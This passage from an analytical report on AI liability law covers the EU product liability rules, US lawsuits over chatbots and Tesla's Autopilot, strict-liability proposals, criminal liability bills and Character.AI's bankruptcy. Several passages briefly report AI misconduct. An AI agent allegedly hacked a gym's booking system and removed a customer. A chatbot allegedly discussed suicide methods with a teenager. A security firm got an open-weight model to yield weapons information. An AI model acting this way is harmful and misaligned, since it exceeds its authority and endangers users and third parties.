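The last row matters most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and says a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. She still has to show that a defect is likely, but this is easier than proving it to the high degree of probability that national law often requires.

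The second row will be less useful at first. Missing logs can trigger the presumption if the law required the product to keep them. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duty, so for now the patient would have to rely on other safety law, such as the rules for medical devices.

The law firm Jones Day, in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, warns that the presumptions may in practice reverse the burden of proof, and reports that Sweden reads them that way. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on them. The worry is understandable because the directive doesn't define "excessively difficult". But the firm being sued can rebut every presumption, and it seems fair to ask it to explain what happened, since it has the logs, the test results and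 the engineers.

### Defences and time limits

A business escapes liability if it proves one of the following:

- it never put the product on the market or into service, or, if it is a distributor, never supplied it;
- the defect probably arose after that;
- the law required the feature that made the product defective;
- the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect;
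- it made only a component, and the defect came from the design or instructions of the company that made the whole product;
- it modified the product, but the defect lies in a part that it did not change.

The second defence is much narrower for software. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control of the product, and remains liable for a defect caused by its software, a substantial modification or a missing safety update. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers therefore stays under the maker's control for as long as customers use it. If a customer carelessly refuses an update that would have prevented the damage, the court can reduce the compensation.

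The fourth is the "development risk" defence, which will be hard to apply to AI. Language models are known to give false answers, so the chatbot's firm could hardly argue that the risk of a wrong dose was undiscoverable. A developer whose model acquires a completely unexpected ability would have a better argument. But the preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts could reconcile this with the defence by asking whether anyone could have discovered that the model might behave unpredictably, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the exact behaviour. Developers of learning systems could then rarely rely on the defence.

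The patient has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, even if it happens through an AI system's continuous learning.

### Sharing liability along the supply chain

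The directive makes a product's manufacturer liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component it built in. In the patient's case, these are the chatbot's firm and perhaps the American developer. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. If it has neither, she can claim from a company that stores and ships its products. A distributor or online marketplace may become liable if it fails to name a responsible business within a month.

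A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, which could apply to a firm that retrains a general model to give medical advice. So does a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. The clinic would not be liable under the directive for using the chatbot rather than making or selling it, so the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless. But if the clinic gave the chatbot its own name and logo, it may have taken on a manufacturer's liability without realising.

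When several businesses are liable, the injured person can collect the full sum from any one of them. Suppose her damage is €300,000 and a court attributes 60 per cent of it to the model. The chatbot's firm may have to pay her the full €300,000 and then try to recover €180,000 from the model's developer. This leaves the businesses, rather than her, to divide the bill and bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

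No contract can limit what a business owes an injured person, but businesses can agree on how to share the cost among themselves. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree to give up its right to recover money from that company. This protects start-ups, but a large developer could still use its bargaining power to push costs onto small firms that build on its model.

### The start date and the national laws

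The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered those marketed before that date. A product that first went on sale on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, closed this gap by changing the text to "after 8 December". Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them later.

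Every member state had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted where the 27 stood about four months before the deadline:

| Stage in August 2026 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
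| First steps | 7 | Including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known public movement | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament scheduled a vote on its bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new law covers apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

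A directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. A claimant can therefore lose a case because the government was late in passing that law. An Austrian court should interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows, but it can't add a presumption that the law lacks. The patient might then have to sue the Austrian state for the delay.

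National laws will also differ, so two people hurt by the same chatbot in different countries may have quite different chances of winning compensation. Finland does not allow the development risk defence at all, while Germany and Sweden keep it. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, which may conflict with the directive. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that Denmark plans to make distributors pay unless they prove that they were not at fault. Denmark also lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, whereas Finland rules out fines for refusing such orders.

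### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 to help people who sue for fault. It would have covered claims by companies and any kind of damage that national law recognises, including financial loss and discrimination. It would also have covered careless deployers, whom the product rules mostly leave out.

Under the proposal, someone considering a lawsuit over a high-risk system could have asked a court to order disclosure if the company had refused a direct request. The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. To use it, a claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the system's output caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. For systems that are not high-risk, the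 presumption would have applied only where proving that influence was excessively difficult.

Suppose a hiring tool automatically rejected an applicant and its vendor had skipped a required bias check. The applicant would not have had to trace the effect of the missing check through the model. The vendor could have rebutted the presumption that the missing check caused the rejection by showing that a corrected version also rejected the application. The applicant would still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal was more modest than strict liability.

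The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law, and the European Parliament argued over it again in October 2026. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says that several members see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

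Kokalari's reply does not address the point about compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. The objection that Europe has too many overlapping rules is fairer, and a short amendment extending the presumption of causation to deployers and financial loss would answer much of it.

### Two lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its founders and Google, which had links to the app's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not prepared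 at that stage to hold that they were speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

The families and companies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle this and several similar cases. The ruling remains useful to other claimants, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine claim negligence and defective design. Adam died by suicide that April at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The case was still awaiting trial at the end of 2025.

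The terms-of-use defence would be weaker under the EU directive, because a contract can't exclude liability to an injured person and a teenager's misuse of a chatbot is often foreseeable. OpenAI's argument about causation would matter just as much in Europe, because a suicide usually has several causes and a court can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

### How the jury divided the damages in *Benavides v. Tesla*

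In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, but in August 2025 a federal jury found both responsible.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both families' losses | $129 million |
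| Driver's share, 67% | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share, 33% | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | $242.6 million |

The driver had already settled separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but Tesla could still appeal.

Under the EU's rule, a third party's carelessness does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect also helped cause the damage. Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver, though a European court would probably have set a lower total. Florida's rule is fairer to a company that is one-third responsible, but the EU's is better for victims because few drivers can pay $86 million.

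Access to evidence also mattered in the trial. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. A patient harmed by a faulty chatbot can't recover evidence this way, because it is on the company's servers.

### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

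The ruling matters because search engines have usually avoided responsibility for the websites they list. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish. But software that summarizes websites writes new sentences, and can introduce an error that appears on none of the pages it used. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's summary falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac's lawsuit in Ontario was still under way in June.

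Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, by applying an error rate of about 10 per cent to more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Most of the errors are harmless, but even a tenth of his estimate would be a serious problem. A higher court could still reverse the German ruling. The new product directive would not replace it, because the directive's list of damage does not include harm to reputation.

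### Can courts set AI standards before regulators do?

Abraham and Sharkey say courts can act first, at least in the title of a podcast, *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (Abraham, 2026). The main argument for courts is that a judge can already apply the ordinary duty of care to a new product, without waiting for a statute. Courts also consider actual injuries, with evidence from both sides, and one large verdict can change how a whole industry designs its products. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law US judges often follow, has a project on civil liability for AI that could make the results more consistent.

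In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, accepts part of this. He expects the law of negligence and related wrongs to be the main control on frontier AI until stronger regulation arrives. But he also sees an urgent need for regulation that would have government bodies or neutral experts investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

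The cases support his caution. More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and a developer may replace its models dozens of times in that period. Garcia's settlement resolved her family's case, but other developers couldn't learn from it which safeguards would have been enough. A jury in another state may reach the opposite conclusion on similar facts. Courts also can't hear a claim about a disaster until after it happens.

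Judges may also set the wrong standard. A court sees the person the chatbot hurt but not the thousands it may have helped, and it can't easily test alternative designs. Regulators make mistakes too, and they can ignore an injury for years when no one can force them to act, whereas an injured person can at least require a court to respond to a claim.

Courts are therefore best placed to set standards for harms that happen often enough to produce many lawsuits, such as bad medical advice or crashes, but poorly placed to decide how much testing a model needs before release if it might help someone make a weapon. Legislators could make lawsuits more useful by requiring developers to keep a working copy of each model version for the three years that a claimant has to sue. They could also require that the regulator receive the safety evidence in any settlement over a death, even if the amount stays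 secret.

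## Holding those who raise the risk accountable

Under negligence law, the developer that bought the $2 million of monitoring owes nothing if the $500 million accident happens anyway, so the victims bear the loss.

A catastrophe is harder to deal with, because a court cannot make a firm with $50 billion pay for a $1 trillion loss. The firm would go bankrupt at $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds that amount.

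### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Strict liability would make that developer pay. It goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

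Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, an activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Driving is dangerous, but so many people drive that courts use negligence for car crashes. Chatbots may also be too widely used to qualify. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law, says he thinks victims have a better case when a developer loses control of a system that most people can't use. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that courts will go even that far under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A legislature would probably have to impose strict liability.

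One reason to make developers pay for every accident, even when they were careful, is that negligence cases examine how carefully a firm did something but seldom whether it should have done it at all, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. A developer would then have to consider both before it trains another model. Victims would also no longer have to prove carelessness from records that only the developer holds, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls an impossible burden. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

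The institute has written a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It makes frontier developers strictly liable for:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

A developer is covered if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and has a model capable of such harm. It can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim can collect full damages from any one of them.

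These limits confine the rule to disasters, but they exclude a lot of serious harm. The $500 million accident falls below the property threshold, and if an accident kills 99 people, their families must still prove fault or a defect.

### The objections to strict liability

Critics worry that strict liability will keep useful products off the market. In an invented example, a model would earn its developer $400 million, be worth $3 billion more to its users than they pay for it, and cause an expected $600 million of harm. The public would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $200 million and would cancel the product.

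*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a rule based on nuclear power law, under which the developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. A firm's own assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap may invite less recklessness than it seems to. Higher prices could also solve the problem in the example. Users could pay another $200 million and still be $2.8 billion better off, and a developer could charge them that much more if its competitors faced the same rule.

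Higher prices don't help a developer that gives its model away. It earns little from each user and can't monitor or recall the copies. But it knows this when it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it knows that people may remove the safeguards. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute's bill makes a developer that publishes weights liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years. That is a sensible compromise, but the clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. A legislature would have to define it, because open developers need to know whether the clause covers them before they release weights they can't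 recall.

The bill protects most small firms through its compute threshold and exempts independent companies that build on someone else's model. But strict liability may not deter small firms enough. A start-up with $20 million loses the same $20 million whether the accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

The objection about users' crimes is the most persuasive. If a customer deliberately uses a model to rob a bank, it seems unfair to make the developer pay. But the thief may be untraceable or penniless, and the Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious uses of AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, which a maker of crowbars can't. It makes sense to hold such a developer responsible for crimes that reasonable monitoring would have stopped, and to keep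 strict liability for disasters and for agents that break in without being told to.

### Weil's charge for uninsurable risk

Even under strict liability, a firm pays only for as much of a catastrophe as it can afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the firm pay for the rest before a catastrophe happens. When the firm causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took of causing a catastrophe.

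Each year, a firm's hypothetical activity has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a separate 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The firm can pay $50 billion, so $950 billion of the larger loss would go unpaid.

expected shortfall = 0.01% × $950 billion = $95 million a year

The court can collect this only when the smaller accident happens, which is once in a hundred years on average.

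extra charge = $95 million ÷ 1% = $9.5 billion

| Expected cost to the firm per year | Strict liability alone | With Weil's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the smaller accident | $10 million | $10 million |
| Extra charge | – | $95 million |
| What it can pay towards the catastrophe | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $15 million | $110 million |

The activity's expected harm is also $110 million a year, so the charge makes the firm bear all of it. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and halves both dangers. The firm won't buy it under strict liability alone, which makes it worth only $7.5 million a year to the firm, but will buy it with the charge, which raises that saving to $55 million.

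The charge depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. It would be $950 million if the chance were 0.001 per cent and $95 billion if it were 0.1 per cent. Two honest experts could disagree by that much, and a jury would have to choose between them.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American law limits when courts can award such sums. In most states, punitive damages require malice, recklessness or something similar, which a careful firm has not shown. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages, but he wants to change it.

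A legislature can change state law on punitive damages but not the constitutional limits on them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal amount.

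Weil's charge in the example is 9.5 times the compensation, just under the outer limit, but a court might allow less because $1 billion is already very substantial compensation. If it allowed only another $1 billion, the firm would expect to pay $10 million a year towards a shortfall of $95 million. Comparable penalties don't support the larger charge either, since California's maximum for breaking its frontier AI law is $1 million per violation.

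Lawyers for the victims could reply that the Court has sometimes counted potential harm as well as actual harm, and that $9.5 billion is small compared with $1 trillion. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, and nearly everyone the catastrophe would hurt is outside the case.

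A statute might avoid some of these problems by calling the payment a risk charge, setting out the formula beforehand and sending the money to the public. Firms would then have fair warning, and the payment would look less like punishment. Courts would still have to decide whether the charge was an excessive fine, and it would be unusual to defend charging a firm that had not been careless.

### When no small accident comes first

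In the example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the smaller accident doesn't happen within ten years, in which case the firm pays no charge in that time. The fear of paying $10.5 billion should still influence the firm throughout, but it will have less influence on a chief executive who expects to leave in three years.

The proposal works less well when small accidents are rare compared with disasters. If the chance of the smaller accident were 0.1 per cent, the charge would have to be $95 billion, but the firm has only $50 billion. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no small accident at all.

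A firm might also prevent only the accidents that trigger the charge. If it halves the chance of the smaller accident but leaves the chance of the catastrophe unchanged, it saves $52.5 million a year while reducing real harm by only $5 million. The court could counter this by recalculating the charge, which would double to $19 billion, but it would need to know that the smaller accident had become less likely. Weil recognises that firms might do this, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

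On that test, the charge suits agents that break into computers, because better containment prevents both minor and major break-ins, but it suits biological weapons poorly, since there may be no minor accident to learn from. Weil also wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes. These would apply before any accident, but preventing harms that come without a warning accident must still depend mainly on testing before release.

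### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue would work better than new rules. In October 2026 the president's AI task force warned developers not to delay reporting incidents or fixing the harm, but didn't say what would happen to those who did. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough. Members of both parties have proposed strengthening it.

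| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Let people sue over AI systems as products | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since 29 September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| GUARD Act (Hawley) | Punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm | Passed committee unanimously, 30 April 2026 |
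| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act is the most developed of the civil proposals. It would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Its strict liability is narrower than that in the Future of Life Institute's bill because the claimant has to prove the defect. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that Congress would be building on lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. That is a reason to be careful with the details, but waiting for verdicts could take years, and lawsuits that families settle don't produce verdicts.

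The bill would let individuals sue in federal court. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. This would spare a small business an expensive lawsuit when the developer can pay.

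Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act focuses on AI agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would especially help third parties. They need the help most, because someone whose computer an agent attacks never bought the product or agreed to its terms.

### Safe harbours

Other proposals would reduce liability. A safe harbour protects a company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions.

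A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and engineers use their products. Developers would first have to publish their key design specifications and a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results), according to PYMNTS. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills would protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Gabrielle Tran (2026) reports in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the White House went further in March 2026 and recommended that states not hold developers liable for others' unlawful use of their models.

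A company that follows a good standard already has some protection, because a court may treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out. A full safe harbour gives the company much more protection, and once it has met the conditions, it has no financial reason to fix a danger that the standard missed. The injured patient also bears the loss under a bargain made between the developer and the state.

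In Dean Ball's plan for private certifiers, certified developers could be fully protected from claims over users' misuse. As an alternative, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took proper care. This is the better option because developers would still have a reason to join, and a victim could still win by showing that the developer knew about a danger and ignored it.

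### What criminal liability requires

Criminal penalties can influence people who don't fear damages, because executives must serve any prison sentence themselves. A conviction normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty mind, and the prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. Depending on the offence, the guilty mind may be intent, knowledge, recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) or, in a few cases, negligence.

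Intent is hard to show when an agent does something nobody asked for. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. American hacking law generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into a computer. But the user may have wanted only a place in the class, the developer had probably never heard of the gym, and nobody can prosecute the agent. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that lawmakers wrote the intent requirement for human perpetrators, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

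Prosecuting the company is not much easier. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime at work partly to benefit the company. But the employee must usually have a guilty mind too, and in a large laboratory the person who sees a warning may not be the one who restarts the test.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to 葉, an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy has said executives could go to jail.

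Every frontier developer now knows that its agents can hack, so most cases against developers would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That is a negligence standard, although Hawley had spoken two days earlier of "reckless" design. Negligence suits a claim for damages, but prison should require recklessness, because engineers working on a new technology will sometimes make honest mistakes that look unreasonable afterwards.

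*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an offence that requires no guilty mind, like the one in British law for companies that let dangerous chemicals escape. Such an offence would make developers more vigilant, but it would also convict those who had tried hard to prevent an escape. Fining the company might be fair in that case, but jailing a careful engineer would not be.

### Who should answer besides the developer

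The developer usually knows the most about a model and earns the most from it, so the developer should usually bear most of the liability. Others should bear a share based on what they knew, what they controlled and how they benefited.

| Actor | Knowledge | Control | Benefit | Suitable liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Warnings that reach management | Can stop a test or release | Pay and shares | Personal penalties for ignoring a serious warning |
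| Deployer | The task and the people exposed | Permissions and human checks | Savings or sales | Negligence |
| Developer that releases open weights | Test results before release | None afterwards | Reputation, related business | Strict liability for foreseeable disasters, for a limited time |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Who the customer is, roughly how much computing it uses | Can refuse or cut off service | Fees | Negligence after a specific warning |
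| Passive investor | Mostly public information | Very little | Profits | Loss of the investment |

The Supreme Court has allowed executives to be punished without proof of intent. In 1975 it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because of rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Officials had warned him, and he had the authority to solve the problem. His fine was only $250, but the principle would suit AI laboratories. Each risky test could have a named executive who must receive the warnings and can stop the test. That executive could not later say that the information had stayed with another team. The executive should pay the penalty personally, since it would not deter them if the company or its insurer paid.

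Deployers should be held accountable for their own choices, such as giving a booking agent access to a whole database. They often can't test the underlying model, but the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto deployers. Its bill would void any contract that makes another business cover a developer's liability for a catastrophe.

Investors are the hardest case, because they supply the money and sometimes the pressure to release early. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay their share of whatever a company's victims can't collect from it. If the firm in the invented example is worth $50 billion and leaves $950 billion unpaid, someone with $50,000 of its shares would owe $950,000. Few ordinary savers would take that risk, and the people who bought the shares would tend to be those with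 no other assets to lose. The institute's bill instead exempts passive investors but covers anyone who controls a frontier developer through day-to-day authority over training or release. A fund that only votes at the annual meeting would lose no more than its stake, but a parent company that sets the launch date could owe as much as the developer.

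## Securing the money for compensation

Someone who wins a judgment against a developer or its parent company can collect only what somebody is able to pay. Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Anyone it still owes for an injury can now collect only from the proceeds of its assets, its insurance, or another defendant with money.

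### What was left of Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023. A year later, its founders and dozens of staff left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Lawsuits were only part of its later trouble. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026).

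The lawsuits made Character.ai hard to sell. Its first banker approached about 28 potential buyers and received one proposal, which was unusable. According to a court declaration quoted in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), buyers thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great.

The December auction went better. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash, of which Disney had paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy. The company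 owed more than $50 million when it filed (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, a family will generally be unable to sue the new owner for what the old one did, and will have a claim only on the money from the sale. The argument for this rule is that few people would bid for a company if they had to take on its lawsuits, and the 28 reluctant buyers suggest this is true. But the new owner gets the models and the users, while the people the product injured share only what is left after the other creditors are paid.

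### Where injured people stand among creditors

American bankruptcy law usually pays creditors in this order:

1. lenders with a claim on particular assets, up to the value of those assets;
2. the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers, bankers and running the business;
3. certain wages, taxes and other priority debts;
4. ordinary unsecured creditors;
5. shareholders.

People with injury claims are usually fourth in line to be paid, alongside unpaid suppliers. So is a family whose settlement the company has signed but not paid. As an invented example, suppose a sale raises $45 million, the first three groups take $20 million, and the ordinary creditors in the fourth group are owed $100 million. Each ordinary creditor gets 25 per cent of what it is owed, so a family with a $4 million settlement receives $1 million.

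Liability insurance can help claimants a great deal, because the payout generally goes to the people whose claims it covers and not to the company's lenders. A solvent co-defendant, such as Google in Garcia's case, also helps.

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. The companies did not disclose the terms, and it is not publicly known whether the families had received all their money before the bankruptcy. It is also unclear what will happen to the claims of people who had not settled. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the lawsuits would be treated, and the company's announcement of the auction result gave no figure for injury claims. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are also among the 20 largest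 unsecured creditors, so some families may have to share the money with states.

Other injured people may never hear that they should file a claim. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told the court its users are not creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app. If a child was hurt and stopped using the app, the parent would probably see neither. The evidence for such claims is also at risk. The company sought permission to pay up to $2.5 million to cloud and safety suppliers because losing them could have wiped out its data. The accounts of under-18s will not pass to the buyer. The judge should require somebody to preserve those records before the old company closes.

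Requiring the company to buy insurance while its product was on sale would have been a more reliable way to secure the money than holding an auction afterwards.

### Matching the source of money to the harm

Tran adopts the political scientist Louis Pauly's way of sorting risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A risk's complexity depends largely on how easily anyone can identify the victims and measure their losses.

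| Risk | Established example | AI example | Suitable source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, short response | An ordinary accident | A clinic's chatbot gives a wrong dose | Private insurance |
| Low complexity, long response | A nuclear accident | A diagnostic model misses cancers that appear years later | Insurance, then a pooled fund, with state backing for the largest losses |
| High complexity, short response | A financial crisis | Agents disable payment systems in several countries | State backing and joint emergency action |
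| High complexity, long response | Environmental decline | People gradually lose access to reliable information | Mainly public spending on prevention, since nobody could list the victims |

One general-purpose model could cause all four kinds of harm, as Tran recognises, so a legislator can't assign each model to a single row of the matrix, and the source of compensation has to depend on the harm. The matrix leaves out the size of the loss. If an agent erased the files on ten million computers, the owners would be easy to identify and their losses fairly easy to measure, but no private insurer could pay for them all. A harm in the first row therefore needs a pooled fund once the losses exceed what the insurance market can cover.

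### What insurers need to price a risk

An insurer has to estimate how often claims will occur and how large they will be. It also needs a clear definition of the event it covers and a way to check that customers are taking precautions. AI makes each of these difficult, because a developer may replace a model before the insurer has a year of claims to study.

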